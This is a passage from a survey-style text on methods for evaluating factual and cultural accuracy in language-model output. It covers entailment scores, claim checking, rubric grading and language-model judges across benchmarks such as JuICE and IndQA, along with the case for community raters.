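An entailment model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) made such models useful for checking summaries. Earlier attempts did poorly because the models were trained on pairs of sentences but had to compare whole documents. Splitting the documents into sentences raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) by five points to 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

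The method has three steps:

1. A program splits the source and the answer into sentences.
2. The entailment model compares each sentence of the answer with every sentence of the source.
3. For each sentence of the answer, the program keeps the highest entailment score (ENT) and the highest contradiction score (CON).

Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, combine the two scores in two ways:

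DIFF = ENT − CON

UNV = 1 − max(ENT, CON)

DIFF is low when the source contradicts the sentence. UNV, short for unverifiable, is high when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If the source is a guide to Indonesian gift-giving, the scores for the birthday answer might look like this:

| Sentence | ENT | CON | DIFF | UNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host thanks the guest and opens the present at once | 0.05 | 0.94 | −0.89 | 0.06 |
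| The scent of jasmine gives the room a peaceful mood | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.92 |

The first sentence clearly fails, but the second counts only as unsupported and would score about the same as a harmless remark about the colour of the wrapping paper.

### Claim checking

The first sentence also contains something true, since the host probably does thank the guest. Claim checking separates the two parts by splitting an answer into atomic facts, meaning statements that each make one point. *FActScore* checks these facts against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia:

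score = supported facts / all facts

When the method was new, one commercial model scored 58%. A later method called SAFE searches Google instead. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists the steps that SAFE applies to each fact:

1. Rewrite the fact so that it makes sense on its own.
2. Check that it is relevant to the question.
3. Write a search query.
4. Run the search.
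5. Decide whether the results support the fact.

The birthday answer contains about three claims: the host thanks the guest, the host opens the present at once, and the scent of jasmine creates a peaceful mood. A search for "the host opens the present at once" could find support on pages about American birthday parties. If the program first rewrites the claim to include "in Indonesia", the search should lead to etiquette guides that contradict it.

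The jasmine claim will probably pass, because many web pages describe the scent as calming, and the answer then scores 2/3. If the program drops the claim as irrelevant, the answer scores 1/2, but the program still misses the problem with the jasmine. A query about jasmine in Indonesia might find its link with funerals, so the result could depend on how the program words one search. Claim checkers have also scored low on real cultural errors.

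A long answer can contain hundreds of facts, and the method needs separate searches for each one. It also depends on someone having documented the subject. *FactBench* (2024) tested *FActScore*'s method on requests from real users and found that many facts had no obvious Wikipedia page, so it checked each fact against the five closest topics. If no page describes a custom, the closest topic may be the same occasion in another country.

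### Rubric grading

In rubric grading, a prompt gives a general-purpose language model the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and the model decides which criteria the answer meets. A large cultural example is IndQA, a test of Indian culture and everyday life that OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts who worked on it include a Kannada dictionary editor, a Punjabi composer and a professor of Odishan temple architecture. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. A model then checks the criteria one by one:

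score = points for criteria met / total points

An Indonesian expert might write these criteria for the birthday question:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that the host puts the present aside to open later | 5 | No |
| Mentions thanking the guest | 2 | Yes |
| Avoids details with unwelcome associations | 3 | Only if the judge misses the jasmine |

The answer scores 2 out of 10 if the judge connects jasmine with funerals and 5 if it doesn't. The expert could have removed the uncertainty by adding a criterion about jasmine, but few people would think of flowers when writing a question about presents. Rubrics therefore work best for errors that an expert expects.

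In IndQA, experts set the standard and the model only has to apply it, which answers the common objection that model judges apply their own taste. However, OpenAI does not report how often the grader agrees with the experts, so IndQA is better evidence that experts can write cultural rubrics on a large scale than that a model can apply them accurately.

OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, which may lower its own models' scores relative to others. The questions also differ between languages, so a lower score in Tamil than in Bengali doesn't show that a model is worse at Tamil.

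### An early test in 19 languages

Kang and colleagues tested whether entailment checking works outside English. They chose 500 people with Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages and asked BLOOMZ-mt, then the largest open multilingual model, to write a biography of each person in each language. One researcher checked a sample of the English biographies against Wikipedia, and another checked a sample of the Chinese ones, counting how many facts in each sentence the page supported. They also checked a set of sentences that each contained only one fact. The table shows how well three automatic scores correlated with the share of supported facts.

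| Score | Ordinary sentences | Single facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Overlap of names and dates | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entailment (ENT) | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Entailment did much better than word overlap on both ordinary sentences and single facts, but it was weaker on single facts. This is clearer from the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score picks out the fully supported items. A random score gets roughly the share of items that are supported. Entailment scored 65 on ordinary sentences, where random scoring got 11, and 68 on single facts, where random scoring got 52, so its advantage over guessing fell from 54 points to 16. This is a problem for claim checking, which relies on verifying one fact at a time.

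Entailment was also poor at finding statements that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted. For ordinary sentences, UNV correlated with the human counts at only 0.28.

The evidence on smaller languages is much weaker because no one labelled biographies in the other 17 languages. Instead, Kang and colleagues compared two versions of the entailment score, one that checked each biography against Wikipedia and one that checked it against other biographies the model had written of the same person. The two versions correlated at 0.55 in English but only 0.05 in Korean, and the researchers concluded that the method fails in low-resource languages.

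That conclusion may be right, but BLOOMZ-mt's Korean biographies averaged two tokens, so there was almost nothing to check. The study treated Korean and Russian as low-resource languages, but current models write both fluently, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They show that entailment could beat word overlap in English and Chinese, but they don't establish how well it worked in Korean.

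### Six kinds of metric compared

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six families of metrics: word overlap, similarity of meaning, trained consistency evaluators, a question-answering method, classifiers that include GPT-4 as a judge, and a combination of several metrics. The study used four dialogue and question-answering datasets and text from 37 models of very different sizes.

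The comparison with human judgement uses existing human labels from only two of the datasets, which the researchers divided into five subsets. The table shows agreement with those labels; chance agreement is between 0.50 and 0.56.

| Metric | Average | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combination of five metrics, including GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Q² (compares answers to generated questions) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
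| Critic (classifier trained on dialogue) | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| UniEval (trained consistency evaluator) | 0.50 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 had the best average but was the best metric on only two of the five subsets. On one question-answering dataset, it scored 0.66, while the combination scored 0.93 and BERTScore 0.83. The averages are also hard to compare because the researchers used weighted F1 for GPT-4 and Critic and the area under the precision-recall curve for the others.

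The last column is better evidence for GPT-4, because every other metric scored at about chance or below on at least one subset. A developer testing a new kind of text can't know in advance which specialised metric will fail, so a judge that does reasonably well everywhere is a sensible choice.

Among the other metrics, BERTScore and UniEval got good results on two subsets in which most answers were hallucinations, but they did so by labelling every answer as a hallucination. Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as a "mirage" of success. A judge that approves everything gets good results in the same way when most answers are sound.

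These results are consistent with *The Illusion of Progress*, in which a small language model used as a judge agreed with human annotators much more closely than ROUGE did. But both studies used English and tested whether a statement was true or agreed with a source, so they don't show whether a judge can recognise something out of place at an Indonesian party.

### Judging in other languages

A judge model that agrees with people in English may not do so in languages it handles less well. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) avoids this problem in its translation test. A model translates an English sentence into another language, such as Kinyarwanda, and then back into English. Three judge models from different companies compare the original with the result, both in English, so no one has to write a reference translation. Burkert and colleagues also checked the judges' scores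 against the judgements of professional annotators.

The judges only compare English with English, though, so agreement with the annotators wouldn't show that they can grade Kinyarwanda. In another part of the benchmark, more than 50 models had to decide whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model reached only 0.36, and the models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. Linguists had picked the hardest sentences they could find, so the models would make fewer such errors on ordinary text. But a judge with the same tendency would still accept text with mistakes if it sounded fluent.

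*KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, is more relevant to culture. It compared a language-model judge's verdicts on 150 answers with those of a Korean-language expert, and the two agreed on 81.3% (kappa = 0.72). Agreement was 91% for single-word answers and 72% for definitions, so the judge did worse on answers that can be worded in many ways, which are also the ones developers most need a judge for.

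### Judges with the norm in their prompt

*The Culture Within* provides the most direct evidence that language models can judge cultural appropriateness. Arif and colleagues turned profiles of 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs, into 9,261 everyday situations. Three open models advised on what to do in each. The researchers varied the prompts, for example by naming the country, stating the real norm or stating a false one.

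Two other open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, then judged whether the advice was aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the documented norm. There were about 170,000 answers to grade across all versions of the prompts. At two minutes per answer, a person would need more than 5,600 hours to grade them.

To test the judges, three people labelled a sample of 65 answers. All three labelled 20 of these and one person labelled each of the rest, giving 105 labels. Gemma's judgements matched 85.7% of the labels (kappa 0.72) and Qwen's matched 86.7% (kappa 0.73). Each judge matched the majority label on 18 of the 20 shared answers.

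The published percentages are detailed enough to work out Gemma's results in full. The table groups partially aligned answers with misaligned ones.

| | Judge: not aligned | Judge: aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: not aligned** | 41 | 2 |
| **Human: aligned** | 13 | 49 |

If the human labels are right, the judge caught 41 of 43 faulty answers, a recall of 0.95. Its precision was 0.76, because it also rejected 13 answers that people accepted. A developer who wants to avoid cultural errors might tolerate these false alarms, since each one only requires a second look at the answer.

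Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than Gemma, had a recall of just 0.24 on the sentences from *JuICE*. The two tests differ in many ways, but probably the most important is that Gemma had the documented norm in its prompt. It only had to compare advice such as "open the gift right away" with a statement that Indonesians wait, which is close to entailment checking and takes no knowledge of Indonesia. Opus had to find errors without being told the norm, which is much harder.

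The human labels have the same limitation, because the three people who assigned them also had the norm in front of them. The study therefore measures whether people and judges apply a written norm in the same way, not whether an Indonesian would find the advice appropriate. All the prompts were in English, and each norm describes a whole country, although customs often differ between regions and generations.

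The evaluation then depends on the norm being correct. Arif and colleagues had people rate whether each situation in the dataset reflected the documented norm, but not whether the norm itself was correct. A judge might not notice an incorrect norm. When the prompt attributed a false norm to a guide to local customs, the three models that gave advice followed the documented norm in at most 7.5% of their answers. The judges were different models, but they would probably also grade by a false norm if their prompt presented it as the standard.

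### Detecting a warning about a known problem

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared judges in several languages with native speakers. The cultural half of their benchmark has 1,000 requests, 100 for each of 10 countries. Each request contains a cultural problem as a minor detail, and the test is whether the model points it out. For example, a user might mention planning to throw bread away, which is disrespectful in Türkiye, while mainly wanting help with something else.

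GPT-5.2 served as the main judge. To check its verdicts, one native speaker from each of seven countries labelled 50 answers in the local language, 350 in all. Its verdicts matched theirs on 87.6% of the answers (kappa 0.75). This is better evidence than the English-only test in *The Culture Within*, because each rater had lived in the relevant country for at least 15 years. But with only one rater per country, we can't tell how often two local people would have disagreed.

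The judge again had help, because its prompt included a short version of the request in which the problem was much easier to spot. The 10 leading models that Choi and colleagues tested recognised an average of 83.2% of the problems when given such short versions, but only 49.9% when given the full requests.

Two of those models also served as alternative judges, which makes it possible to compare how they did with and without the short version.

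| Model | Problems flagged when answering the full request | Agreement with human raters as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.4% | 85.1% |

The two columns measure different things, and the second covers only five countries. Still, both models missed more than a third of the problems when they answered the requests themselves. If they judged answers without the short version, they could easily miss many of the same problems and approve answers that ignored them.

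The judge also checked only whether an answer had flagged one known problem, so an answer that warned about the bread and then recommended an unsuitable gift would still pass. Choi and colleagues designed the test to measure awareness of particular sensitivities, and the judge seems reliable for that purpose. The result is weak evidence of how well a judge would find every cultural error in a story.

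### Counting cultural items

Grading answers one at a time also misses problems that only appear across many answers, such as the pictures in which every Pakistani man had a beard. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, developed a way to measure the cultural content of large collections of text. It uses a language model to find cultural items but not to judge them:

1. A model writes 500 short texts for each prompt, such as one about an American reading a favourite book.
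2. GPT-4o-mini extracts the relevant items, in this case books and authors, and marks each as specific or general.
3. A program looks up each item in Wikidata, a free database that gives every entry one identifier in all languages. *To Kill a Mockingbird* and its German translation, *Wer die Nachtigall stört*, therefore count as the same book.
4. The program calculates four scores from the items it has matched.

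The scores are:

granularity = specific items / all items

diversity = number of different items

specificity = items from the country in the prompt / all items

consensus = items that occur in both of two languages / items that occur in either

Suppose three English texts name *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once, and three German texts name *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. The diversity is 2 in English and 3 in German. The specificity is 1 in English but 2/3 in German, because *The Hobbit* is British. The two languages share one book out of four, so the consensus is 0.25.

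Zhao and colleagues applied this to seven models, 13 languages and 19 countries and regions. In one case, a model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 English texts about American readers. Each text would look fine to a judge grading it alone, but together they show that the model portrays Americans' reading very narrowly.

The method scales to millions of texts, and extraction worked well in the four languages that native speakers checked, with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.95. But Wikidata had no match for 26% to 36% of the items, depending on the topic. Many of these were books, songs or dishes that the model had made up. The scores use only matched items, so an invented dish doesn't lower them. A real local dish missing from Wikidata would also be excluded.

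The scores also ignore how a text uses an item. A story that describes khakhra as a freshly cooked breakfast would get full credit for naming a specific Indian food, even though an Indian reader objected to that description. Zhao and colleagues say the method covers concrete things such as food, clothing and music, but not values or moral reasoning. They had planned to include Hausa and Yoruba, but left them out because the open models' texts in these languages were often unrelated to the prompt.

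## Cultural errors that language-model judges miss

Most of the judges that agreed well with people were given a reference answer, a documented norm or a summary of the problem they had to find in their prompts. A developer checking a new story about Bangladesh usually has none of these, so the judge has to detect an error such as the coffee shop without help. *JuICE* tests judges in this situation, and they do much worse.

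### How local readers marked the errors

The test has 1,050 answers to everyday requests, including stories, creative ideas and practical advice, with 150 for each of seven combinations of country and language. The answers about the United States are in English, while those about South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh are half in English and half in the country's main language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B wrote the answers, with a limit of 400 words, and another model corrected the grammar so that small errors wouldn't dominate the marking.

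The 44 readers were native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. They worked in two stages:

1. Two people read each answer separately and highlighted any words that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, with an explanation. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same.
2. People then checked the marks. If a person had made the mark, the other reader checked it. If a model had made it, both readers did. The researchers kept a mark only if every checker agreed.

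Two local people therefore agreed on every error in the final set. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 7,470 errors, or about seven per answer. Some are language errors, such as calling soy milk *kacang kedelai*, which means soybeans in Indonesian. About 40% are thick, counting unsuitable tone as well as the thick cultural types.

Eight of the ten Korean readers were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi readers were men, so a more representative group might have marked different things.

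### What the judges found

Each judge received the request and the full answer, and marked the wrong words in each paragraph. A mark counted as correct if its overlap with a validated error was above 0.2:

overlap = words in both marks / words in either mark

If the readers marked "coffee shop" and the judge marked "at a coffee shop", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. If the judge marked a whole sentence of 12 words, the overlap is 2/12, or 0.17, and the judge gets no credit even if it detected the same problem.

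| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores describe judges from the first half of 2026.

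Recall depended on the type of error. The next table gives the range for the six judges with the best F1.

| Type of error | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistake (thin) | 0.36–0.72 |
| Wrong fact about the culture (thin) | 0.38–0.69 |
| Wrong connotation (thick) | 0.25–0.55 |
| Wrong specificity (thick) | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing context (thick) | 0.19–0.31 |

Even the best of these judges missed more than two thirds of the missing-context errors. Differences in where the judges marked the start and end of an error don't fully explain this, because their recall was low even when they only had to decide whether a sentence contained an error. It was 0.10 to 0.31 for missing context, compared with 0.25 to 0.60 for wrong facts.

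The gap between thin and thick errors is generally smaller than these ranges suggest. Averaged over 14 judges, including some weak ones, recall was 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language. The true gap could be wider, because a model sorted the errors into types and its labels agreed only moderately with human ones (kappa 0.56, against 0.59 between two humans). But the judges also missed many wrong facts, which a fact-checker might be expected to catch.

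### Black garlic and the limits of checking facts

The researchers also tried two existing methods on the same answers. One was a norm check, in which a model decides whether an answer fits a documented custom. Of the 210 answers checked, 98 passed, but these still had an average of 6.1 validated errors each, compared with 8.6 for those that failed.

One request was about Korean desserts, and the documented norm was that garlic bread in Korea is often sweet. The answer said that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The language-model judge accepted this, presumably because it also described garlic in something sweet. Korean readers rejected it because they knew of no such desserts. *JuICE* classes the error as incoherence, since black garlic and truffles are both real but don't belong together in Korean baking.

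Someone who asks about Korean desserts presumably wants to know what Koreans would recognise as one. A few bakeries selling black garlic ice cream wouldn't show that Koreans recognise it as a Korean dessert, even if they could be said to make the claim factually true.

The other method, claim checking, used a model to extract the cultural assumptions behind each sentence, then searched for evidence in a separate step. For example, the sentence "She hurried downstairs where her mother had made paratha and lentil soup" implies that paratha and lentil soup are common breakfast foods in Bangladesh and that houses there often have more than one storey. Any assumption without supporting evidence counted as an error.

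| Source of evidence | Claims without support | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 11,052 of 15,134 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 2,958 of 15,134 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

These scores are close to what random guessing would produce. The judges' results on single sentences imply that about 18% of sentences contained an error, so a program that flagged sentences at random would have a precision of about 0.18. The test is somewhat unfair to claim checking, since the validated errors include language mistakes that no fact-checker would look for.

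Checking claims against Wikipedia produced many false alarms because Wikipedia has no entry for most small details of daily life. Google Search missed errors because it could find support for almost anything that exists somewhere. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim in a passage that readers had marked as wrong. For example, one answer passed the check because it correctly defined *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but it wrongly presented *han* as part of mourning at funerals. Koreans use the word for a much broader historical feeling.

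### What the human readers overlooked

The same data are good evidence in the judges' favor. In the first stage, people marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer, but the final set averages 7.11. Models found many of the additional errors, and people confirmed most of those. The table shows the average number of marks per answer for four of the seven settings, with the share that the checkers confirmed in brackets.

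| Answers | Human reader | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, in English | 2.44 (64%) | 1.55 (84%) | 1.65 (86%) |
| Indonesia, in Indonesian | 3.46 (72%) | 3.88 (88%) | 3.78 (88%) |
| Bangladesh, in Bengali | 2.92 (87%) | 9.47 (91%) | 6.57 (93%) |
| Bangladesh, in English | 1.00 (73%) | 4.99 (88%) | 2.91 (87%) |

The human figures seem to be averages per person, because the US numbers don't add up otherwise. Across all seven settings, people confirmed about three quarters of each other's marks. One reader therefore found about 1.7 of the 7.1 validated errors in an answer, or 24%, while the best judges found more than half. Two readers together found at most 3.4, so at least half of the validated errors were found only by a model.

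This comparison overstates the models' ability, because confirming an error is easier than finding one. A plausible explanation may persuade readers to object to something that hadn't bothered them. That matters little for a factual error, such as naming a degree that a university doesn't offer, but it matters more for thick errors, where the reader's own reaction is the standard. Thick errors also made up a larger share of the errors that people detected (46.5%) than of those detected by Gemini (39.1%) or GPT-5.1 (24.0%). Mistakes of fact and grammar are easier to agree on, which may be why people confirmed errors marked by the models more often than errors marked by other people.

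Errors that the readers overlook also make a judge look less precise than it is. Suppose an answer has eight errors and the readers marked only four. A judge marks six of the eight, including three that the readers marked, and nothing else. Its measured precision is 3/6, or 0.5, but its true precision is 1.

This explains most of the drop in F1 when the researchers counted only errors that a person had detected. The best F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.26 because errors that only a model had found now counted as false alarms, even though two people had confirmed each one. Judging by the published scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision fell from 0.46 to about 0.17, while its recall fell only from 0.55 to 0.46.

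Recall on the human-detected errors is the fairer measure of whether judges catch the errors that local readers notice. It excludes errors that the readers overlooked, and it gives no advantage to newer versions of the two models that helped build the full set. The highest recall was 0.48, for Gemini 3 Flash, so every judge missed more than half of the errors that local readers had found on their own.

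### Stories from five African communities

A judge that misses many individual errors might still give sensible overall scores. Ochieng, who led the study of WhatsApp messages in Nairobi, tested this with Ali and other colleagues in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026). They used 199 illustrated stories about managing diabetes in everyday life. Seven models wrote the stories for five communities, in Portuguese for the Xichangana community of Mozambique and in English for the other four.

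Nineteen people scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100 on how well the stories fitted its culture. Five language models that can also read images used the same scale. The researchers ran each model three times and averaged its scores. In the table, agreement between raters is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores for the same story are no more alike than their scores for different stories.

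| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters | Judges' correlation with raters | Average human score | Judges' average minus human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 65.6 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 57.4 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 76.2 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 24.5 | +36 to +45 |
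| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 62.8 | −1 to +15 |

The judges did well on Luo. As a rough rule, one rater's scores correlate with the community's underlying view at about the square root of the agreement between raters, which gives 0.79 for Luo and 0.90 for Hausa. All five judges' scores had a correlation of at least 0.79 with the average Luo rating, but none reached 0.90 for Hausa.

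None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 40 stories, a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the judges may have had a weak ability that the study was too small to detect. Disagreement between the two raters is unlikely to explain the low correlations, because the reliability of their average score was 0.77, which would allow a correlation of up to about 0.88.

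For Xichangana, the main problem was that the judges scored the stories higher than the raters did. The raters gave nearly all the stories low marks, which helps explain why they agreed so little on how to rank them. The judges' averages were between 60 and 70, a range that means a story broadly fits the community. One rater complained that the Portuguese text used gerunds in a Brazilian way. Another objected to a character who wore a hat to a medical appointment, which people in the community consider disrespectful.

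Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct the judges, because two of them scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language teaching in ten African languages, also found that its judge, GPT-5.2, was too strict. GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than native speakers did on most criteria, with the smallest gap on coherence and naturalness.

Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the cultural errors that a language-model judge misses, because its answers can be consistent across runs and still differ from those of human raters. Ochieng and colleagues asked human raters and language-model judges to mark the exact words that made a story feel connected to the culture. The judges' marks matched across runs with an average F1 of 0.78, while pairs of human raters reached 0.42. But the judges' marks matched the human ones with an F1 of only 0.22, even when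 partial overlaps counted.

### Missing knowledge

The judge may miss an error because it lacks information about the custom. If so, it should do much better when the prompt supplies that information, and several studies have found that it does.

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,191 riddles collected from native speakers in 62 communities. One riddle is to name "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 means 9 November, and the answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". Native speakers marked models' answers to the riddles. Two language-model judges given the riddle writer's answer in the prompt agreed with the native speakers about as well as the native speakers agreed with one another (kappa 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.80).

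The two judges wrongly rejected about 5% of the answers that native speakers had labelled simply as correct, but 25% to 29% of those labelled as valid alternatives to the writer's answer. Recognising an alternative takes knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. The judges also shared about two thirds of their errors, so a second judge is a weak safeguard against missing knowledge in the first.

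Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar effect in a task unrelated to culture. They gave three judges statements to check, with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Having the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

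Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, judges should do best on American answers, because the United States is well documented. In *JuICE*, the average F1 was lowest for American answers, at 0.214, and highest for Bangladeshi answers in Bengali, at 0.419. The mix of errors confounds this comparison. About 70% of the errors that people found in American answers were thick, while the Bengali answers had many plain language mistakes. Models had also found far more of the errors in the Bengali answers, and other models can probably find the same ones.

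Models trained for a region weren't better judges of it. On Indonesian answers, SEA-LION, a model adapted for Southeast Asia, had an F1 of 0.263, while a similar-sized general model from the Qwen family had 0.260. The extra training may simply not have included the right knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a version of SEA-LION solved more riddles than the Qwen model they compared it with, but its advantage wasn't significantly larger on riddles from its own region.

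A model can also have learned a custom and fail to apply it. When Arif and colleagues named only the country, their three models picked the documented behaviour from two options in 76% to 87% of cases, but only 58% to 75% of the advice they wrote in their own words matched it. The models usually followed a false norm when the prompt contained one, but the researchers also tried blocking that norm inside two of the models as they answered. The share of good answers rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma, about the same as when the prompt contained no norm, so both models still had the correct knowledge.

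These models were giving advice, but a judge could have the same problem. This would fit with another result from *JuICE*, in which definitions and examples of thick errors helped judges find more of them without describing the custom at issue.

### Fluency taken for accuracy

Judges may also approve of a text because it reads well. In the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, the judge agreed closely with the linguist about language quality but hardly at all about cultural accuracy. Good language may have caused the high marks for accuracy, but a judge that could assess Igbo grammar and not Igbo customs would produce the same pattern. Similarly, fluent Portuguese may have raised the judges' scores for the Mozambican stories, or the judges may have been unable to assess whether it matched how Mozambicans speak.

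A better test changes the fluency and keeps the answer the same. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) did this by inserting four true statements that interrupted the flow of the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Almost all the judges became less likely to accept the answer, so fluency does seem to affect verdicts. However, a judge might reasonably take irrelevant statements as a sign of confusion. The questions were also factual ones from Google searches. Finally, a judge that becomes stricter about every answer isn't necessarily better at telling true from false.

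Language-model judges may not even recognise fluency in less common languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges' scores correlated significantly with the native speakers' for grammar (0.46) and coherence (0.33), but not for whether the text was proper Bashkir (0.16). On that criterion, the judges ranked GPT-2 above a much newer model from the Russian company Yandex, while native speakers ranked them the other way round. Good Bashkir is unlikely to have misled the judges, since they couldn't tell it from bad Bashkir.

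*JuICE* can't show how much fluent writing makes judges miss cultural errors, because a model had cleaned up the grammar of every answer. Measuring that would require pairs of answers with the same cultural error, one polished and one clumsy.

### Absence and presence

The low recall for missing context suggests that omissions are harder for judges to detect. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can hold knowledge and fluency nearly constant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error. The judges also received the consultation transcript, so they had all the facts they needed.

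The researchers measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the matching note without the error. Guessing would get this right half the time (0.5). Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was omitted. In an earlier study that the paper cites, doctors caught omissions about as often as other objective errors, so the difficulty may be specific to language models.

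*AbsenceBench* (2025) used an even simpler task, giving models a document and a copy with some text deleted and asking them to identify what was missing. According to Fox and colleagues, models that could spot insertions with an F1 of at least 86% did on average 57% worse on deletions. One proposed reason is that a model attends to the words in its input, and deleted text leaves none to attend to.

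Cultural omissions are less clear-cut than a deleted sentence. In one of the missing-context errors in *JuICE*, a football fan in a Seoul sports bar is drinking soda, where Koreans would expect beer with the fried chicken. The text leaves out the beer but also includes a visible wrong detail, the soda. The scoring also required judges to mark particular words, which is awkward when the problem is something the text leaves out, because two readers could notice the same gap and highlight different sentences.

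The African raters described some stories that had no obvious mistakes but lacked cultural detail altogether. An AmaXhosa rater called one of them "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". A judge that looks for errors would find nothing to flag in such a story, because no single word is wrong.

In the medical study, the judges found more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Rewording the question or taking several votes made little difference. The better of two such listing methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

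A judge could use the same method on the answer that left two religions out of a list for Indonesia, by checking whether it names each officially recognised religion. A story about an Indonesian wedding has no transcript or official list to start from, so the judge would have to list what an Indonesian reader would expect to find. It could do that only if it already had the relevant cultural knowledge.

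## The case for raters from the community concerned

People who live in a culture are the obvious source of the cultural knowledge that a judge lacks. Supporters of community evaluation go further and argue that, for thick errors, the judgement of local readers is itself the standard. No reference work can settle whether a wedding scene in Pune feels right, so in their view the scene fails if people who grew up there find it absurd.

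On this view, local people should do more than fill in a form. Qadri and colleagues want the people depicted to help decide what an evaluation measures. They point out that raters usually have to fit their reactions into categories researchers chose, and that researchers often dismiss objections that don't fit. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* makes a more political argument, objecting that labs in San Francisco, working mainly from English data, determine how chatbots answer people whose languages and histories they barely know.

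Raters from the community can also spot advice that is impractical where they live. Sitaram, in *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, gives the example of an Indian police officer whose knees hurt after long hours on patrol. A chatbot suggests a ski machine and stretches against wall-mounted bars. The exercises may be medically sound, but few Indian police stations have the equipment, and an Indian reader would notice this at once.

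People from elsewhere may also accept stereotypes that local readers reject. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, cites a study of generated images in which raters from outside a region were more likely than local raters to accept exaggerated pictures of it as representative.

Community members can choose the questions, set the criteria and give the grades. The table shows who did each in four South Asian projects, including an early one that *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) describes.

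| Project | Material | Questions | Criteria | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues | Images of South Asia | Participants | Participants, in discussion | Participants, mostly as comments |
| Bhagat and colleagues | Stories about India | Researchers | Researchers, based on participants' comments | Local annotators |
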